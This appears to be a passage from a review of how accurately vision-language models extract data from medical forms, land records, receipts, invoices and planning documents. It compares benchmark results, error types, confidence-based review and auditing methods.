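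The leading models differ much more in cost than in quality. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $31.97 per task, Gemini 4 Carbon $6.29 and GPT-6.1 Sol $1.11, though all three scored within ten points of one another. The top model varied by industry, with Carbon first in healthcare and Opus 5.5 in construction, but these leads are weak evidence because each industry had only 20 tasks on average.

### Medical forms

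Handwritten forms require less planning, but a model has to get many small fields right. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 49 real maternity records from South Africa. Each form has nearly 200 fields, and busy staff had used abbreviations, private codes and notes outside the boxes. The table shows the median share of fields each model got right and how often it filled in a field that was blank on the form.

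| Model | All fields | Filled fields only | Blank fields given a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 78 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85 | 76 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 84 | 73 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 73 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 74 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75 | 64 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 57 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57 | 31 | 17 |

Blank fields raise the overall scores because they are easier to get right. The last column, which Pather and colleagues call the hallucination rate, equals 100% minus the accuracy on blank fields for every model. It therefore omits values invented for filled-in fields, although they describe it as the proportion of fabricated outputs. The scores imply that about half of the fields were blank, so even GPT-5.4, which had the lowest rate, would have invented around six entries on a form this long.

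Accuracy also depended on the kind of field. Leading models often exceeded 90% in sections with mostly fixed choices, but none had a median above 56% in the section on test results, where staff had squeezed in extra dates and notes. In free text, even Gemini 3.1 Pro made one word error for every two words in the reference.

Simpler forms gave better results. In *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on scanned forms from a health system in Texas. On forms for assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, where parents and teachers mostly circle or mark a number, it read an average of 97.5% of the scores on each page correctly. With one worked example in the prompt, it reached 97.5% on forms for one common dementia test and 91.1% on forms for another.

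The model scored only 68.7% on a page where patients draw a clock. Sometimes it did not recognize the type of page, and those cases scored zero. Many of the drawings were also ambiguous. If the two hands are equally long, one pointing at 12 and the other at 4, the time could be 12:20 or 4:00. Some of the errors are therefore reasonable readings that differ from the annotator's.

Invented values accounted for 13.8% of the errors on the cognitive tests and 17.3% on the attention-deficit forms. An invented score in a blank row is especially dangerous because it can change the total used in a diagnosis.

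Handwriting also lowered accuracy on death certificates. Hsu and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which models extracted the immediate cause of death correctly 86.3% of the time overall and 75.7% when it was handwritten. Running OCR first can add errors. In a test on cancer reports in *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models*, the OCR program turned the Roman numerals "I/IV" into "1/9", and the language model copied the mistake.

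### Kinds of extraction error

Two models with the same accuracy can make errors with very different consequences. Mantle's *Assets & Wealth Extraction Benchmark* sorts errors into useful classes. Its rankings are less useful here because Mantle sells software for the industry it tests and uses synthetic documents. The examples below are based on an imaginary fund letter dated September 30 that reports a loss of $1,284 thousand.

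| Error | What the model returns | A check that might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No figure for the loss | Require a value in the field |
| Wrong scale | A loss of $1,284 | Compare with the previous period |
| Wrong sign | A profit of $1,284 thousand | Add up the accounts |
| Rounding | A loss of $1,300 thousand | Add up the accounts |
| Near date | October 1 | Compare with the end of the quarter |
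| Other wrong value | Last year's loss | Compare with last year's letter |
| Invented | A revenue figure the letter does not give | Look for the figure on the page |

Mantle reports invented values separately and does not subtract them from accuracy, so a model could have perfect accuracy by this measure and still add false entries to a database.

Invoices and receipts are well suited to automatic checks because their numbers have to add up, though checking the sum would not catch a wrong supplier name or invoice number. For *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built ReceiptBench from 10,656 real receipts, tickets and hotel bills. It requires totals to match exactly, whereas ChartQA allows a 5% margin. Models also have to convert dates to a standard format, infer the currency from an address and list every item with its price.

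### Small models trained on one kind of document

Errors in a reference number are hard to catch because there is no total to check it against. In Bangladesh's handwritten land registers, one wrong digit in a plot number attaches land to the wrong record. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system now in government use that drafts digital versions of these records for staff to check. The records are not allowed to leave government offices, so the researchers trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that runs on a single consumer graphics card.

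They trained it on about 130,000 pages and tested it on villages that were not in the training data. The score is an average of exact matches for single numbers and partial credit for lists and owners' details. The table also gives the share of characters that a reviewer would have to change.

| Model | Index pages: score | Characters to change | Full records: score | Characters to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
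| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on the registers | 95.0 | 2.3% | 96.8 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with two examples | 78.7 | 10.3% | 81.2 | 12.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with two examples | 36.3 | 52.7% | 48.9 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with two examples | 32.3 | – | 47.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 3.3 | – | 23.0 | – |

Qwen3-VL-235B scores 97.1 on DocVQA, but that test uses mostly English office papers, so a high score is very weak evidence of how well a model reads handwritten Bengali. Training on relevant material mattered far more than model size.

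The insurer John Hancock found a similar pattern with printed material. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models on 3,000 synthetic checks. The best of these models had F1 scores above 0.98 on 750 other checks, higher than every commercial system without such training. GPT-5 was the best commercial model, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very badly on dates. Synthetic checks that follow a template are an easy case for training, so the advantage from training may be smaller for invoices from hundreds of suppliers.

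### How much checking a draft needs

Munim and colleagues use the model's confidence to decide how carefully a person should check each page. A field's confidence is the lowest probability the model gave to any of its tokens. If every field on a page reaches 0.99 and no automatic check raises a warning, the reviewer only has to confirm the values. On index pages, the confidence rule alone would send 52.8% of pages to this quick check, and 99.3% of those were completely right, compared with 86.8% of all pages. But in five of the 15 test villages, fewer than 99% of the quick-check pages were completely right, so an office should audit these pages separately when it starts on a new village.

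Agreement between two models can serve the same purpose. Hsu and colleagues accepted a page automatically if GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini gave identical results. They report that this covered 63.8% of pages, with 97.5% accuracy on those pages, compared with 88.0% for the best single model on all pages. The 63.8% includes pages with no scores to extract, and the models agreed on only about 57% of the rest. The pages they agreed on are also likely to be easier, so much of the gain in accuracy comes from leaving out the hard ones.

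Checking a draft can be much faster than typing. *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs* (2026) gives rare measurements from everyday work, covering 50 trained annotators and several million fields over three months. Confirming a correct value took 0.3 times as long as entering one by hand, and correcting a wrong value took 1.1 times as long. If a share a of the fields is right, the average time per field, relative to manual entry, is:

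0.3 × a + 1.1 × (1 − a) = 1.1 − 0.8 × a

At 95% accuracy this comes to 0.34, so staff would work about 2.9 times as fast. Munim and colleagues measured almost the same gain in a separate test, where four operators were 3.0 times as fast on index pages and 2.9 times as fast on full records. At 80% accuracy, staff would still work 2.2 times as fast, according to the formula.

These speeds do not measure the errors that reviewers miss. In the land-record test, 59 of 60 checked index pages matched the reference, compared with 56 of 60 typed by hand, so using drafts did not visibly reduce accuracy. But the operators knew they were taking part in a study, and 60 pages are too few to detect a small rise in errors.

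### Invoices and planning records

Gosmar and Zenezini (2026), in *MADP*, report that an invoice system in use at a company handled 97.0% of 955 documents, meaning that 926 stayed in the AI system instead of going to older software or a manual portal. This figure does not measure accuracy, because people may have corrected any number of those 926 documents.

The test covered 100 documents. A language model that read the PDFs directly got 60.0% right, the full system without human corrections got 92.5%, and human review raised the result to 98.5%. The largest gain came from software that converted each page to structured text before extraction. The published percentages are hard to interpret because 92.5% of 100 documents is not a whole number. Gosmar also heads AI at Tesisquare, a software company, so an outside audit would be more convincing.

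Extract is a British government tool that turns old planning documents into digital records and maps. It uses Google's Gemini to read scans, blurry maps and handwritten notes (Larter, 2025, *UK government harnesses Gemini to support faster planning decisions*). In *Extract evaluation*, the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence compared the tool's output with 413 existing records. It estimates that 59% to 72% of drafts need only minor edits, and concludes that Extract is "not suitable to be an automated solution".

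Extract was better with dates than with maps. For tree preservation orders, it recorded the order's date correctly in 93% of records, compared with 66% for records made by hand. The manual records scored lower mostly because people had left the field empty. When a document didn't give the order's date, Extract usually left the field blank but occasionally used another date from the page.

Repeating the process would fix only some of the bad maps. Over three runs, 64% of documents gave a good draft every time, 14% gave a mixture of good and poor drafts, and 22% gave a poor draft every time. According to the evaluation, Extract would roughly halve the total time needed, but confidence in this estimate is low because it comes from a few users in test sessions.

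MHCLG Digital (2026), the housing ministry's digital team, announced in June 2026 that Extract was available to every council in England. The team wrote that around two thirds of cases "needed" only minor edits, as if the figure came from officers' work. It matches the evaluation's estimate, which comes from comparing drafts with existing records. Officers review every output, so a count of their actual corrections would be valuable.

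### Errors in everyday use

News reports describe some serious mistakes but don't show how common they are. In 2025, ProPublica examined an AI tool that the US government used to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It used older models and processed only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, so the errors came from text extraction and the tool's design rather than from reading page images. The engineer who wrote the tool said staff later corrected the errors.

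Fortune (2025) reported that a London patient was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-generated summary falsely recorded diabetes. The summary also included a made-up hospital address. Health officials called the incident a one-off human error. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this case without knowing how many summaries the tool had produced and how many of them someone had checked.

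None of these studies measures how many errors remain in records that staff have approved during ordinary work. No public audit of this kind appears to exist for VLMs that read medical forms, invoices, contracts or company filings. Companies do publish estimates of savings, such as Cohere's claim that its software could cut one financial firm's processing costs by more than 98%. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere Parse 5 loses the benchmark on points*, notes that this figure comes from a model of the workflow, not an audited deployment.

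The missing figure depends on which documents arrive and how people check the results, so laboratory tests cannot provide it. A test set may leave out the worst scans, and a supplier may change its invoice layout after the test. Reviewers may become less careful after confirming hundreds of correct values in a row.

Counting reviewers' corrections is also not enough to measure a model's error rate, because reviewers miss some errors. If reviewers correct 4% of fields and catch 80% of the model's errors, its error rate is 5%, and 1% of fields are still wrong after review. If the same 4% is only half of the errors, the error rate is 8%, and 4% of fields are still wrong.

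An audit can distinguish them. Someone who has not seen the model's draft re-enters a random sample of approved records from the originals, and a second person settles any differences. If a sample of 300 records contains no errors, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its records contain one. The office needs to repeat the audit whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of documents changes.
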